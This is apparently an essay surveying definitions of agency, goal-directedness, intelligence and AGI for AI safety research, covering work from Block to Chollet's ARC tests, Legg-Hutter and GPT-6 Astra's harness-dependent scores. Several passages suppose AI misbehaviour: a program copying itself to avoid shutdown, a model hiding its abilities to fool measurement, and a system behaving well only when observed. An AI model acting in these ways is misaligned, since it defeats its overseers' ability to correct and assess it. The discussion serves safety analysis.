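Another reader of Filan's post compared an ordinary lid with a superintelligent one that has its own manufacturing equipment. Both keep the water in, but the superintelligent lid would do so even if people tried to remove it. This suggests looking at how a system responds to interference. Kenton and colleagues quote a definition along these lines that Alex Flint proposed in 2020. He calls something an optimising system if it predictably ends up in one of a few target states from a much wider range of starting points, even when something disturbs it.

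For example, a program can find the square root of 2 by starting with any positive number x and repeatedly replacing it with the average of x and 2/x. If someone overwrites the current value with 5 while the program is running, the next four values are about 2.7, 1.72, 1.44 and 1.4145, so it is almost back at √2 ≈ 1.4142. By contrast, if we take some of the water out of a bottle with a lid, the water doesn't go back in.

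But a cup of tea cools to the temperature of the room from any starting temperature, and does so again if we reheat it. A defender could say that the tea is a very weak optimising system, because it can cope with so few disturbances. If we seal it in a vacuum flask, it cools slowly, whereas a robot with the job of cooling the tea could open the flask. On this view, optimisation comes in degrees, and a system has more of it if it can overcome more kinds of obstacle.

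This makes the tea less of a problem, but a tree then scores very well. Many trees can lose branches, or even the whole trunk, and grow back. An epidemic can also recover from many attempts to stop it. Premise 1 is arguably true of both in a loose sense, since trees and viruses take over resources. But people control an epidemic with vaccines, which would be no use against a program that deceives its operators. A safety researcher deciding what kind of precaution to take needs a narrower category.

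The definition also excludes some systems that clearly pursue goals. A weak chess program playing against a grandmaster tries to win, but the game moves predictably towards its defeat. We could call the grandmaster and the board an optimising system, but that leaves out the program. Kenton and colleagues make the related objection that the definition doesn't identify which part of an optimising system is the agent and which is its environment. Flint suggested looking at whether a system can be redirected to a different target, but they reply that changing almost anything in a system changes where it ends up, so it isn't clear how this test would pick out the agent.

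### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett approached agency through prediction. We take the physical stance when we predict what something will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. We take the intentional stance when we treat it as a rational agent and ask what it would do given its beliefs and desires. The physical stance works better for a falling stone, because saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola.

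Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation. A "device" description of a system specifies directly how it responds to its inputs, and an "agent" description specifies a goal and assumes that the system pursues it fairly well. If we think beforehand that the two types of description are equally likely to be right, then after seeing some behaviour,

P(agent)/P(device) = P(behaviour | agent)/P(behaviour | device).

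Suppose the observed behaviour has a probability of 2⁻¹² under the agent descriptions together and 2⁻²⁰ under the device descriptions. If an agent and a device were equally likely beforehand, the odds are now 2⁻¹²/2⁻²⁰ = 2⁸, or 256 to 1 in favour of an agent, which is a probability of 256/257 ≈ 99.6%. Both 2⁻¹² and 2⁻²⁰ are tiny because any particular long sequence of actions is improbable, but only their ratio matters. Someone who thought beforehand that a device was 1,000 times as likely as an agent would end up with odds of 256 to 1,000, or a probability of about 20% that it is an agent.

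The team tested the method on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle is heading for one of the balloons, with some chance of a mistake at each step. In the device descriptions, its next move depends only on its last move and what is in front of it. The table gives the odds calculated from the team's published likelihoods.

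| Path | Better description | Approximate odds |
|---|---|---|
| Circles, for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million to 1 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | Agent | 940 to 1 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | 98,000 to 1 |
| Towards one balloon, then another, if agents can change goals | Agent | 7 × 10¹⁴ to 1 |
| The same path, if agents can't change goals | Device | 10¹² to 1 |
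| Random moves, for 100 steps | Device | 12 to 1 |

The clumsy route to the blue balloon gives stronger evidence of an agent than the direct route to the magenta one. The path is longer and the balloon is harder to reach, so the triangle had more chances to do something else. The odds for the random path are misleading, because the method assumes that one of the two types of description must be right. It can therefore strongly favour one even when both predict the path poorly, as they do here.

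The path that changes direction is the most revealing case, because whether the triangle counts as an agent then depends entirely on whether we allow agents to change their minds. Orseau and colleagues accept that their definition is relative to an observer, as their subtitle indicates. This is reasonable for an account of how people explain behaviour but awkward for premise 1, because whether a system will resist shutdown doesn't depend on which descriptions an observer has thought of.

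Filan objects that definitions based on prediction fail when we have the source code, because we can then compute what the system will do without mentioning its goals. The general version of Orseau and colleagues' theory partly answers this by giving a description n bits long a starting weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so a very long program starts with a very low weight. But someone who has read the program knows it is the right description, and no longer has any reason to give it a low probability.

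Letting the devices include every possible program also creates a technical problem. One of those programs consists of a planner and a goal, so it predicts exactly what the agent description predicts. If the planner takes k bits to write, the odds in favour of an agent can't rise much above 2ᵏ, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run, so that a program that imitates an agent in this way receives a larger penalty.

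Kenton and colleagues raise two further objections. The first is that the method can't provide much evidence from very simple behaviour. If a mouse chooses once between left and right, a device that chooses at random would make the same choice with probability ½, so the odds in favour of an agent can't exceed 2 to 1. The second is that the method considers only what a system actually does. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe is perfect for stopping the flow, so it might count as an agent. This objection isn't very strong for the rock, because "it stays where it is" is an excellent device description, but it would be stronger for something complicated that produced the right behaviour by accident.

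### Different effects, different actions

In Kenton and colleagues' own definition, an agent is a system that would act differently if its actions had different effects. This excludes the rock, which wouldn't change its size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit counts as an agent because it would change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price.

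They illustrate the definition with a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The floor is icy, so the mouse goes the way it chooses with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the opposite way. If it chooses right, it gets the cheese with probability

pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = 0.675 + 0.025 = 0.7,

and if it chooses left, with probability 0.3. Now suppose we make the ice so slippery that p falls to 0.25. Choosing right now succeeds only 30% of the time and choosing left 70%, so a mouse that wants the cheese and has learned about the ice will switch to left. If it goes on choosing right, that is evidence that it isn't an agent with respect to the cheese.

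Two more experiments help identify the mouse's goal. If we stop its position from affecting whether it gets cheese, it should stop adjusting to the ice, which would show that it cared about its position only as a means of getting cheese. If we stop its choices from affecting anything, it should also stop adjusting to where the cheese is. A system that kept adjusting would be responding to the cheese for some other reason, as a weathervane responds to the wind. Kenton and colleagues prove that a procedure based on such experiments correctly identifies agents and their goals, but the proof assumes that agents always choose the best available action, which real mice don't do.

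A thermostat fails the test. If we rewire a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold, making the room colder. But the designers would have built the thermostat differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Kenton and colleagues draw the same distinction for AI systems that learn by trial and error. The training process is an agent because it would have produced different behaviour in a different environment. The finished system generally isn't, because it no longer adapts after training.

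The definition also works well for Filan's liver. If the chemicals the liver makes had different effects on the body, natural selection would probably have produced a different liver. But the liver would be the same if bank balances depended on it in a different way. So the liver and natural selection together may count as an agent, but not one that pursues money.

For premise 1, however, excluding finished systems can be misleading. Suppose training has taught a program to copy itself to another computer whenever someone tries to shut it down. It may keep doing this after training even if copying no longer helps it. The program isn't an agent by the causal test, but its operators still have a problem. Kenton and colleagues say that detecting goal-directed behaviour often requires including the process that created the system, and this seems to be such a case.

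Language models make the boundary harder to draw. Suppose we tell a model that two buttons have swapped functions, and it presses the other one. Its behaviour has adapted, although its training is over and the rule that turns its inputs into outputs hasn't changed. The model passes the test if the message counts as making it aware of the change, but not if the message is just another input. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise a more general version of this objection in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. The test requires us to separate ordinary variables, such as where the mouse goes, from "mechanism" variables, such as the rule by which it decides. They show that the mouse example can be written with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only in the version that has them, though both versions describe essentially the same situation.

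Even so, the causal definition can expose mistakes about real designs. A system that recommends articles might learn to push readers towards extreme views, because their clicks are then easier to predict. One proposed remedy is to reward the system for the clicks that a model of the reader predicts, instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues ask whether the recommendations would change if reading the articles affected people's opinions differently. The recommendations would change if the developers built the model from records of past clicks, because readers who reacted differently would leave different records, which would lead to a different model and then different recommendations. So the system may still be influencing opinions in a goal-directed way, and the remedy may not be safe.

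### Biological conditions and frames of reference

All of these definitions allow a machine to be an agent in principle. In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde published a more demanding biological account. They require an agent to be an individual that distinguishes itself from its surroundings, to be the source of its own activity, and to regulate that activity by norms of its own. The account belongs to the same tradition as autopoiesis. A bacterium swimming towards sugar qualifies, because its survival depends on how well it swims. A mule also qualifies, but a thermostat doesn't, because people choose its setting and the room's temperature makes no difference to the thermostat.

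A program that sends emails and spends money to carry out an instruction probably doesn't qualify as an agent under the biological definition either, because its goal comes from a user and it will go on existing whether it succeeds or fails. The definition may be right about agency in nature, but a safety researcher who relied on it would overlook this program, which could still buy things nobody wanted or try to prevent its user from cancelling the task.

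In 2025 David Abel and colleagues argued that whether something is an agent can only be settled relative to a frame of reference. They considered conditions much like the biological ones and argued that each requires us to choose where the system ends, which events count as its own actions, what counts as having a goal, or what counts as adapting. The thermostat fails the causal test alone but passes if we count its designers as part of the system. The triangle that changes direction is an agent only for observers who allow for changing goals.

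Agency can depend on the choice of frame without being merely a matter of opinion. A passenger on a train is at rest relative to the train and moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and both statements are objectively true. But physicists have a rule for converting speeds from one frame to another, so people who use different frames make the same predictions. We have no such rule for agency. If two researchers choose different frames and disagree about whether a system is an agent, they may also disagree about whether it will resist shutdown, and then at most one of their frames is useful for safety.

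### Measuring goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues measure how goal-directed a system is instead of sorting systems into agents and non-agents. Like Orseau and colleagues, they ask how well a goal predicts behaviour. For each possible degree of success at the goal, they model a system that achieves that degree of success and otherwise behaves as randomly as possible. They then compare the model that best predicts the actual behaviour with random guessing.

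Suppose a mouse can go left or right, always knows where the cheese is, and goes towards it 80% of the time. The best prediction is that it will do so with probability 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to its actual choices is then 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 ≈ −0.50, compared with ln ½ ≈ −0.69 for a random guess. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference,

−0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19.

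A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, and one that moved at random would score 0. A mouse that always avoided the cheese would also score 0.69, because the measure captures departures from chance in either direction.

The highest possible score for a single choice is the logarithm of the number of options. A bottle lid has only one option, so its score can't be more than ln 1 = 0, which excludes it as an agent. But MacDermott and colleagues warn that the score depends heavily on which variables we look at. Any predictable system gets the highest score if its "goal" can be to do exactly what it does. For this reason, they say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to its own text wouldn't be very informative. A system may also get a low score because nobody thought to measure the variables its goal involves, so a low score is weak evidence that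 a system is safe.

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, use a different measure, which is how fully a model uses its abilities to achieve a goal that someone has given it. If R is the model's average result, R₀ the result of acting at random, and R* the best result that its abilities allow, then

goal-directedness = (R − R₀)/(R* − R₀).

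In one task, a model is given three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block as often as it likes, but a typical measurement is wrong by about 10%. Averaging 16 measurements of an 8-centimetre block reduces the typical error from 0.8 to 0.2 centimetres. The team first tests how accurately the model estimates the height of a single block when that is its only job, then simulates how tall the towers would be if the model estimated every block that accurately.

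Two blocks picked at random from a set of five make a tower averaging 15 centimetres, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. Suppose a model can measure blocks well enough to average 17, but its towers average only 16.5. Its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15)/(17 − 15) = 0.75. Compared with a perfect builder instead, it would score 1.5/2.5 = 0.6. The difference matters because a model with poor abilities can still be fully goal-directed if it does as well as they allow.

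The team tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, on this task and three others that involved planning. Most fell short of full goal-directedness, often because they didn't measure the blocks enough times when measuring was only part of the task. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Scores were fairly consistent across tasks, and prompts that urged the models to try harder helped only somewhat. The team couldn't systematically test "thinking" models, which reason at length before answering, because those models kept making up the environment's replies. The models tested are also now well behind the best available, so the results are more useful as a demonstration of the method than as a description of current systems.

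Everitt and colleagues interpret a low score as unwillingness to use an ability. But combining several skills may be a separate ability that the models lacked, and the weak effect of encouragement fits this explanation at least as well. The team also left out runs, mostly from the smaller models, that didn't finish within a reasonable number of steps, although failing to finish could itself be a sign of weak goal-directedness.

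A model could also make too little effort in both parts of the test. If it measured single blocks as carelessly as it measured them for a tower, R* would be too low and the model would appear fully goal-directed. The same would happen if it deliberately hid its abilities. The formula also considers only the goal in the instructions, so a model that neglected them to pursue some other goal, which is the kind safety researchers worry about most, would get a low score.

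### Choosing a definition for a purpose

The table applies five of the definitions to three cases. The last case is AlphaGo's network playing without a search, assuming the network doesn't search internally.

| Definition | Bottle lid | Thermostat | Go network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes an outcome much better than it would otherwise be | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Searches internally for what scores well | No | No | No |
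| Brings about a target state despite disturbances | No | Yes, with the heater and the room | Yes, against weaker players |
| An agent description predicts it better than a device description | No | About equally | Yes |
| Would act differently if its actions had different effects | Only with its designers | Only with its designers | Only with its training |

Someone who wants to inspect a system before running it needs a definition based on mechanism, such as internal search. Finding a planner and an objective inside a network would be a good reason for caution. But MacDermott and colleagues describe reverse-engineering neural networks as still in its infancy, so for now failing to find a planner is only weak evidence that the network doesn't have one.

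An investigator who has only a record of a system's behavior can compare agent and device descriptions of it. The causal definition suits designers, who can ask what a system would do under different conditions and often test this in simulation. It is particularly useful for finding out whether a system has an incentive to influence something it is supposed to leave alone. Convergence on a target is a better criterion for groups of programs that restart one another, because such a group may be hard to stop even if none of its members is an agent. Everitt and colleagues' measure suits developers who want to track how reliably successive models carry out instructions, as long as the models aren't concealing their abilities.

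When we decide which systems need extra safeguards, overlooking a dangerous system is usually worse than taking precautions with a harmless one. It may therefore be sensible to join several tests with "or" and take precautions if any of them is positive. Suppose each of three tests misses 20% of the dangerous systems and gives a false alarm for 10% of the harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the combination misses only 0.2³ = 0.8% of the dangerous systems, but it gives a false alarm for 1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% of the harmless ones. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a system that behaved well whenever it was observed could evade every behavioural test, and adding more such tests would hardly help.

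## Defining intelligence and general intelligence in machines

A system can pass a behavioural test of agency by behaving in the right way for the wrong reason. The same problem arose much earlier for definitions of machine intelligence, because the best-known proposal was a test of behaviour.

### Turing's test and a table of conversations

The mathematician Alan Turing began *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) with the question "Can machines think?" He rejected defining "think" by how people normally use the word, because an opinion poll could then settle the question, which he thought absurd. He replaced the question with a game in which an interrogator exchanges written messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which. A machine then takes the man's place. In the version now called the Turing test, a judge exchanges typed messages with a person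 and a machine, and the machine passes if the judge does no better than chance at telling them apart.

McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that Turing meant passing his test to be a sufficient condition for intelligence, not a necessary one. A counterexample would therefore have to pass the test without being intelligent, so a dog that fails because it cannot type does not refute the claim.

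The philosopher Ned Block described one in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* in 1981. He first improved the definition he was attacking. If being intelligent means passing the test, then no result can be mistaken, but human judges do make mistakes. Joseph Weizenbaum's program of the 1960s, about 200 lines long, imitated a psychiatrist by looking for key words such as "father" and answering with stock questions. His secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Judges might also fail an intelligent machine because its style seemed machinelike. Block therefore removed the judge and defined conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. He chose the word "capacity" so that people who are paralysed or pretending to be stupid still count as intelligent.

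Block imagines a machine that stores every conversation two parties could type in an hour in which the second party's replies are all sensible. There are finitely many, since people can type only so much in an hour. When someone types sentence A, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with A, picks one at random, and types its second sentence, B. If the person answers with C, it finds the conversations that begin with A, B and C, and types the fourth sentence of one of them. It can reply sensibly to anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster".

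Block supports this verdict with a story about Jones, who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones has black against one and white against the other, and he relays each grandmaster's moves to the other. Once we know this, we stop thinking he is a genius. The machine likewise only repeats what its programmers thought of, so if it makes a clever pun, one of them wrote that pun. By contrast, a machine with general methods for learning and solving problems could produce puns that nobody had put into it, so programmers don't deserve the credit for everything a program does. Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the process that produces it.

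Block doesn't say what sort of process intelligence requires. He thinks he doesn't have to, because we could reject a definition of life that implied paper clips were alive even if we had no better one. That is true, but our verdict on Block's machine deserves less weight, because nobody has experience with such a machine as everyone does with paper clips. One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner processes.

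### Could the table exist?

Block's lookup table of conversations would be far too big to build. Block considers an estimate that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful 20-word sentences and that an hour's conversation contains about 100 of them. That makes (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings, many more than there are particles in the universe. McDermott arrives at a much larger number. He assumes that each of the judge's messages has at most 500 characters and uses mainly common words, which allows about 3.3 × 10³⁶⁷ messages. Fifty messages then give roughly (10³⁶⁷)⁵⁰ = 10¹⁸³⁵⁰ conversations. (McDermott writes 10¹⁷⁵⁰⁰, which is also far too many to store.) The volume of the observable universe is only about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ cubic Planck lengths (a Planck length is about 10⁻³⁵ metres).

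This limits how long a conversation the table could cover. English text carries very roughly one bit of information per character, so there are about 2ⁿ plausible messages of n characters. The universe contains about 2 × 10¹⁸⁵ ≈ 2⁶¹⁶ cubic Planck lengths, so a table with one entry in each could cover only about the first 616 characters the judge types, which would take a few minutes to type.

Whether this matters depends on what the Turing test is for. Block replies that he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is, and a merely possible machine is enough to refute a theoretical definition. But McDermott quotes a reply by Jack Copeland and Diane Proudfoot, who argue that Turing claimed only that a machine that passes in the actual world thinks, which a table that can't actually exist doesn't refute. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, tries to accommodate both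 views by treating a pass as very strong statistical evidence of intelligence, given how little information the universe can hold, but not as logical proof. A language model fits on a few disks, so it can't be looking up whole conversations, although it may have memorised many common exchanges.

A defender could also amend the definition to require sensible replies without exponentially growing resources. Block calls this ad hoc, but Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two pioneers of AI, had independently described the task of intelligence as averting an exponential explosion of search. The condition therefore has a rationale beyond excluding one machine. Block also objects that human brains may only postpone the explosion. The amendment could instead require the machine's storage to be vastly smaller than the number of conversations it can handle, a condition people easily meet. Block then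 imagines a computer that works out what you would type by calculating the path of every particle in your body. He thinks this computer wouldn't be intelligent either, but that is much less obvious than it is for the table.

McDermott doubts even that the lookup table is unintelligent. Suppose scientists write a program that accurately models a human mind, and automatic rules then convert it into a table, much as programmers replace a slow calculation with stored results. McDermott argues that if we would call the original program intelligent, we can't rule out that the converted one is too. A critic might answer that looking up a logarithm isn't the same as working it out. The table is at best a moderately firm counterexample, and it counts only against the claim that intelligence consists of sensible conversation.

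### Reward across all environments

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter wanted a definition that didn't depend on human conversation at all. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they describe intelligence informally as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula for it is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ).

The symbols have the following meanings:

- π is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action in the light of everything that has happened so far.
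- μ is an environment, which answers each action with an observation and a reward. In one simple example, the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and receives a reward when it is right.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter consider only environments that never give a total of more than 1, so V is between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on which computer has to run the program, so they first choose a "reference machine".
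- Σ means that we add up the results for all such environments that a computer can describe, and Υ is the agent's intelligence.

Each extra bit of complexity halves the weight 2^(−K(μ)), so simpler environments count for more. Legg and Hutter justify this by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests often rely on the same principle. For example, the expected next number in the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers and gives 58 for the fifth. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to connect intelligence with good decisions in many environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

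The definition sensibly gives specialists low scores. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion but could do nothing else. If the shortest description of chess is 1,000 bits long, perfect play adds at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁻³⁰¹ to Deep Blue's score. A simple program that records which actions have been rewarded would score higher, because it would do slightly better than chance in a great many environments. But neither program's exact score can be calculated, because no program can compute K in general. Legg and Veness (2011) note in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes the definition hard to turn into a practical test.

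### The choice of reference machine

Suppose there are only two environments, with complexities of 3 and 5 bits, and two agents. Agent A gets the full reward in the first environment and nothing in the second, and agent B does the opposite. Agent A then scores 2⁻³ = 0.125 and agent B scores 2⁻⁵ ≈ 0.031, so A is four times as intelligent as B by this measure. But on a different reference machine, the second environment might have the shorter description, and B would then score higher.

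| Reference machine | K of first environment | K of second environment | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3 | 5 | 0.125 | 0.031 |
| Alternative | 5 | 3 | 0.031 | 0.125 |

The ranking reverses, although neither agent has changed.

Legg and Hutter describe K as nearly independent of the reference machine. If one machine can simulate another with a program q bits long, switching between them lengthens any description by at most q bits. That hardly matters when comparing the complexity of files a million bits long. But a 10-bit change alters an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the environments with the shortest descriptions have the largest weights.

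Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, prove that any agent a computer can run comes arbitrarily close to the top Υ score on some reference machine. The choice of machine can also bring AIXI's score close to zero. AIXI is a theoretical agent that always takes the action with the best expected reward, averaged over all the environments that fit its experience, and it has the highest possible Υ if it uses the same reference machine as the measure. Suppose that AIXI's first action is to move. We can choose a new reference machine for the measure that puts 99% of the weight on an environment where moving first means no reward ever, while staying still first brings the full reward. AIXI then scores at most 0.01, and an agent that never does anything scores at least 0.99.

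Ruling out contrived machines would require an accepted account of which machines are natural, and there isn't one, though Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. We could accept only machines that have a short translation program to some standard machine, but we would still have to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried weighting machines by how easily the others can simulate them, and found that no stable set of weights exists. Choosing weights for the properties of life is similarly difficult. We can trust a comparison between two agents if it comes out the same on every machine that anyone would seriously propose, but the formula alone doesn't give a single ranking.

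The definition also includes an agent much like Block's table. Leike and Hutter use a version of the measure in which later rewards count for less, and show that an agent can score almost as well as AIXI by storing what AIXI would do in the first k steps and acting arbitrarily afterwards. If each step counts for 0.95 times as much as the one before, everything after step 90 makes up only 0.95⁹⁰ ≈ 1% of the total weight, so a table covering 90 steps scores within 0.01 of AIXI. With two possible signals at each step, the table would need about 2⁹⁰ ≈ 10²⁷ entries. Anyone who agrees with Block about the conversation table should regard this agent as a false inclusion, and changing the reference machine won't exclude it.

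### Efficiency at acquiring skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist François Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skills over some range of tasks, a definition that does exclude such tables. The measure takes into account what the system had built in (its "priors"), how much experience it needed, and how far the tasks differ from those it has met before. Suppose two programs both win 80% of their games at a new board game, one after 10 practice games and the other after 10,000. They are equally skilled, but if they had the same priors, the first is more intelligent by this measure. Chollet argues that with unlimited priors or experience, a developer can build a system that is highly skilled at any number of tasks but can't generalise to others. Block's machine is an extreme case, because it has every reply built in.

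Legg and Hutter mention an old disagreement about whether a young child, who adapts quickly, is as intelligent as an adult, who can do much more. Chollet's definition favours whichever of them learns more from the same experience, but some people who do badly by that standard are clearly intelligent. For example, a person with brain damage that prevents new long-term memories may still reason well and hold a thoughtful conversation. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) makes a similar point about machines. It measures efficiency as useful structure gained per unit of energy, so a trained system that has stopped learning has a current efficiency of zero, but its intelligence isn't necessarily zero.

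Chollet could answer that the person still picks up new rules within a single conversation, and that the machine could learn again if someone restarted its training. The second answer raises the difficulty about dried tardigrades again, since we would have to say how much outside help "could" allows. In the dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), one speaker doubts that the sprawling everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but finds it hard to deny that such skill acquisition is a manifestation of intelligence.

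Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) tests to apply the definition. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few examples of coloured grids changed by a rule, works out the rule, and applies it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to solve by memorising. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that these puzzles may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle rather than general intelligence. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, broadens the task to unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so players have to explore, work out the goal, and plan how to reach it.

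### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 OpenAI's model scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one "harness" and 99.9% with another, both the highest scores so far. A harness is the software that shows the model each stage of the game and passes on its moves. Buntz (2026) gave the same two figures on the same day in *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter*.

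The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models. It gives a model all the information it needs to solve each game, but the model has to select what goes in the notes it carries forward. The Provider Adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its own models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses long conversations. OpenAI could also set how much Astra reasoned before acting.

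| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points more with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. Many reports, including one of TNW's own, had compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, without mentioning that Sol had used the Standard harness. With the same harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement. Harnesses affect other models' scores too. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported in July that retaining reasoning and condensing conversations tripled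 its scores. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even larger effect for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, which it says scored 99.95% with the software vendor's own harness, compared with an official 30.16%.

Which score measures Astra's intelligence depends on what we count as the system. The human players remembered their own reasoning between moves, so it seems reasonable to let Astra do the same. But engineers who had studied the games could build useful hints into a harness, and those hints would be priors under Chollet's definition. This is less of a worry for the Provider Adapter, because OpenAI's features are for long conversations in general. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models from different developers and the adapter to find out what a model can do with its developer's own tools, and its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes the two.

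ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra exceeded this standard of efficiency in one respect, the number of actions it used per level. ARC Prize had tested about 500 members of the public and recorded the median number of actions among those who completed each level. With the adapter, Astra used fewer actions than the median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep using fewer actions than AI systems.

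ARC Prize nevertheless did not claim that Astra was AGI. This wasn't a change of standard, since it had said when it launched the test that a perfect score wouldn't prove that a system was AGI. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of what people do in the real world. ARC Prize also thinks that a future AGI should be able to solve the test with the Standard harness, which Astra did not do. It therefore treats passing the test as necessary for AGI but not sufficient.

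Counting actions also leaves out most of a model's experience. A person who has never seen a game and a model that has practised on thousands of similar ones might both need 40 actions to finish a level. Under Chollet's definition, the person would count as more intelligent. To apply the definition strictly, we would need to know how much the model's training had prepared it for games like these.

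### A list of human abilities

In *A Definition of AGI* (2025), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". To measure this, they use the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental abilities tend to go together in people. They divide intelligence into ten domains and combine an AI's results in each into an AGI Score, with AGI at 100%.

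This definition avoids the main weakness of the ARC tests, since a system can't meet it by being good at one kind of puzzle. But a total score can hide a serious gap. Suppose each of ten domains counts for 10%. A system that is perfect in nine but can't store new long-term memories scores 90%, the same as one that is slightly below standard in all ten. The first might be useless for a job that takes more than a day to learn, while the second might do it adequately. A score of 100% can't hide such a gap, because it requires meeting the standard in every domain. The score is therefore more reliable for defining AGI than for measuring how close a system is to it.

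Requiring ability in every domain excludes cases that should count, as similar requirements do in definitions of life. A well-educated adult who has been deaf from birth is generally intelligent but would score zero on processing sound. She isn't a counterexample, because the definition applies only to AI. But a machine with exactly her abilities would not count as AGI, and it is hard to see why hearing should make the difference.

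The choice of domains depends partly on what kind of machine is being measured. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the psychological theory lists 16 broad abilities, including smell, touch and movement, whereas the ten domains are for digital intelligence without a body. Hendrycks and colleagues say they rely on humans because humans are the only existing example of general intelligence. This raises the same difficulty as having only one example of life, because some features of human intelligence may be peculiar to our species.

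Another reason to be careful with tests that psychologists developed for people is that abilities that go together in people may not go together in machines. Someone who does well on one mental test usually does fairly well on others, so a good result in algebra is evidence of other abilities that nobody has tested. A program can do algebra perfectly and be unable to remember what its user told it yesterday. *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) draws on Boyd's account of natural kinds and proposes treating general intelligence as a cluster of properties instead of a checklist. This approach would require finding out what makes a machine's abilities occur together, as well as how many it has. If nothing does, an AGI Score of 80% is weak evidence of how well the machine would do on any task that the test didn't include.

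*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* also points out that neither the list of abilities nor Chollet's definition specifies whether a system must set its own goals to count as AGI, or whether doing set tasks on request is enough. The distinction matters for safety research because a system that only answers questions requires different precautions from one that starts its own projects.

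### Definitions by economic work

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This functional definition doesn't mention conversation, puzzles or human psychology, and its criterion matters to people who work for a living.

The problem with this definition is that the value of work depends partly on how many people or machines can do it. Suppose AI systems outperform people at tasks worth 60% of all wages. They meet the definition of AGI because they do most economically valuable work better than people. Companies start using them, and the price of those tasks falls by 90%. Work that used to be worth $100 is now worth $46, with $6 for the tasks AI does better and $40 for the rest. The systems now outperform people at only 6/46 ≈ 13% of economically valuable work, so they are no longer AGI, although they can do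 everything they could do before.

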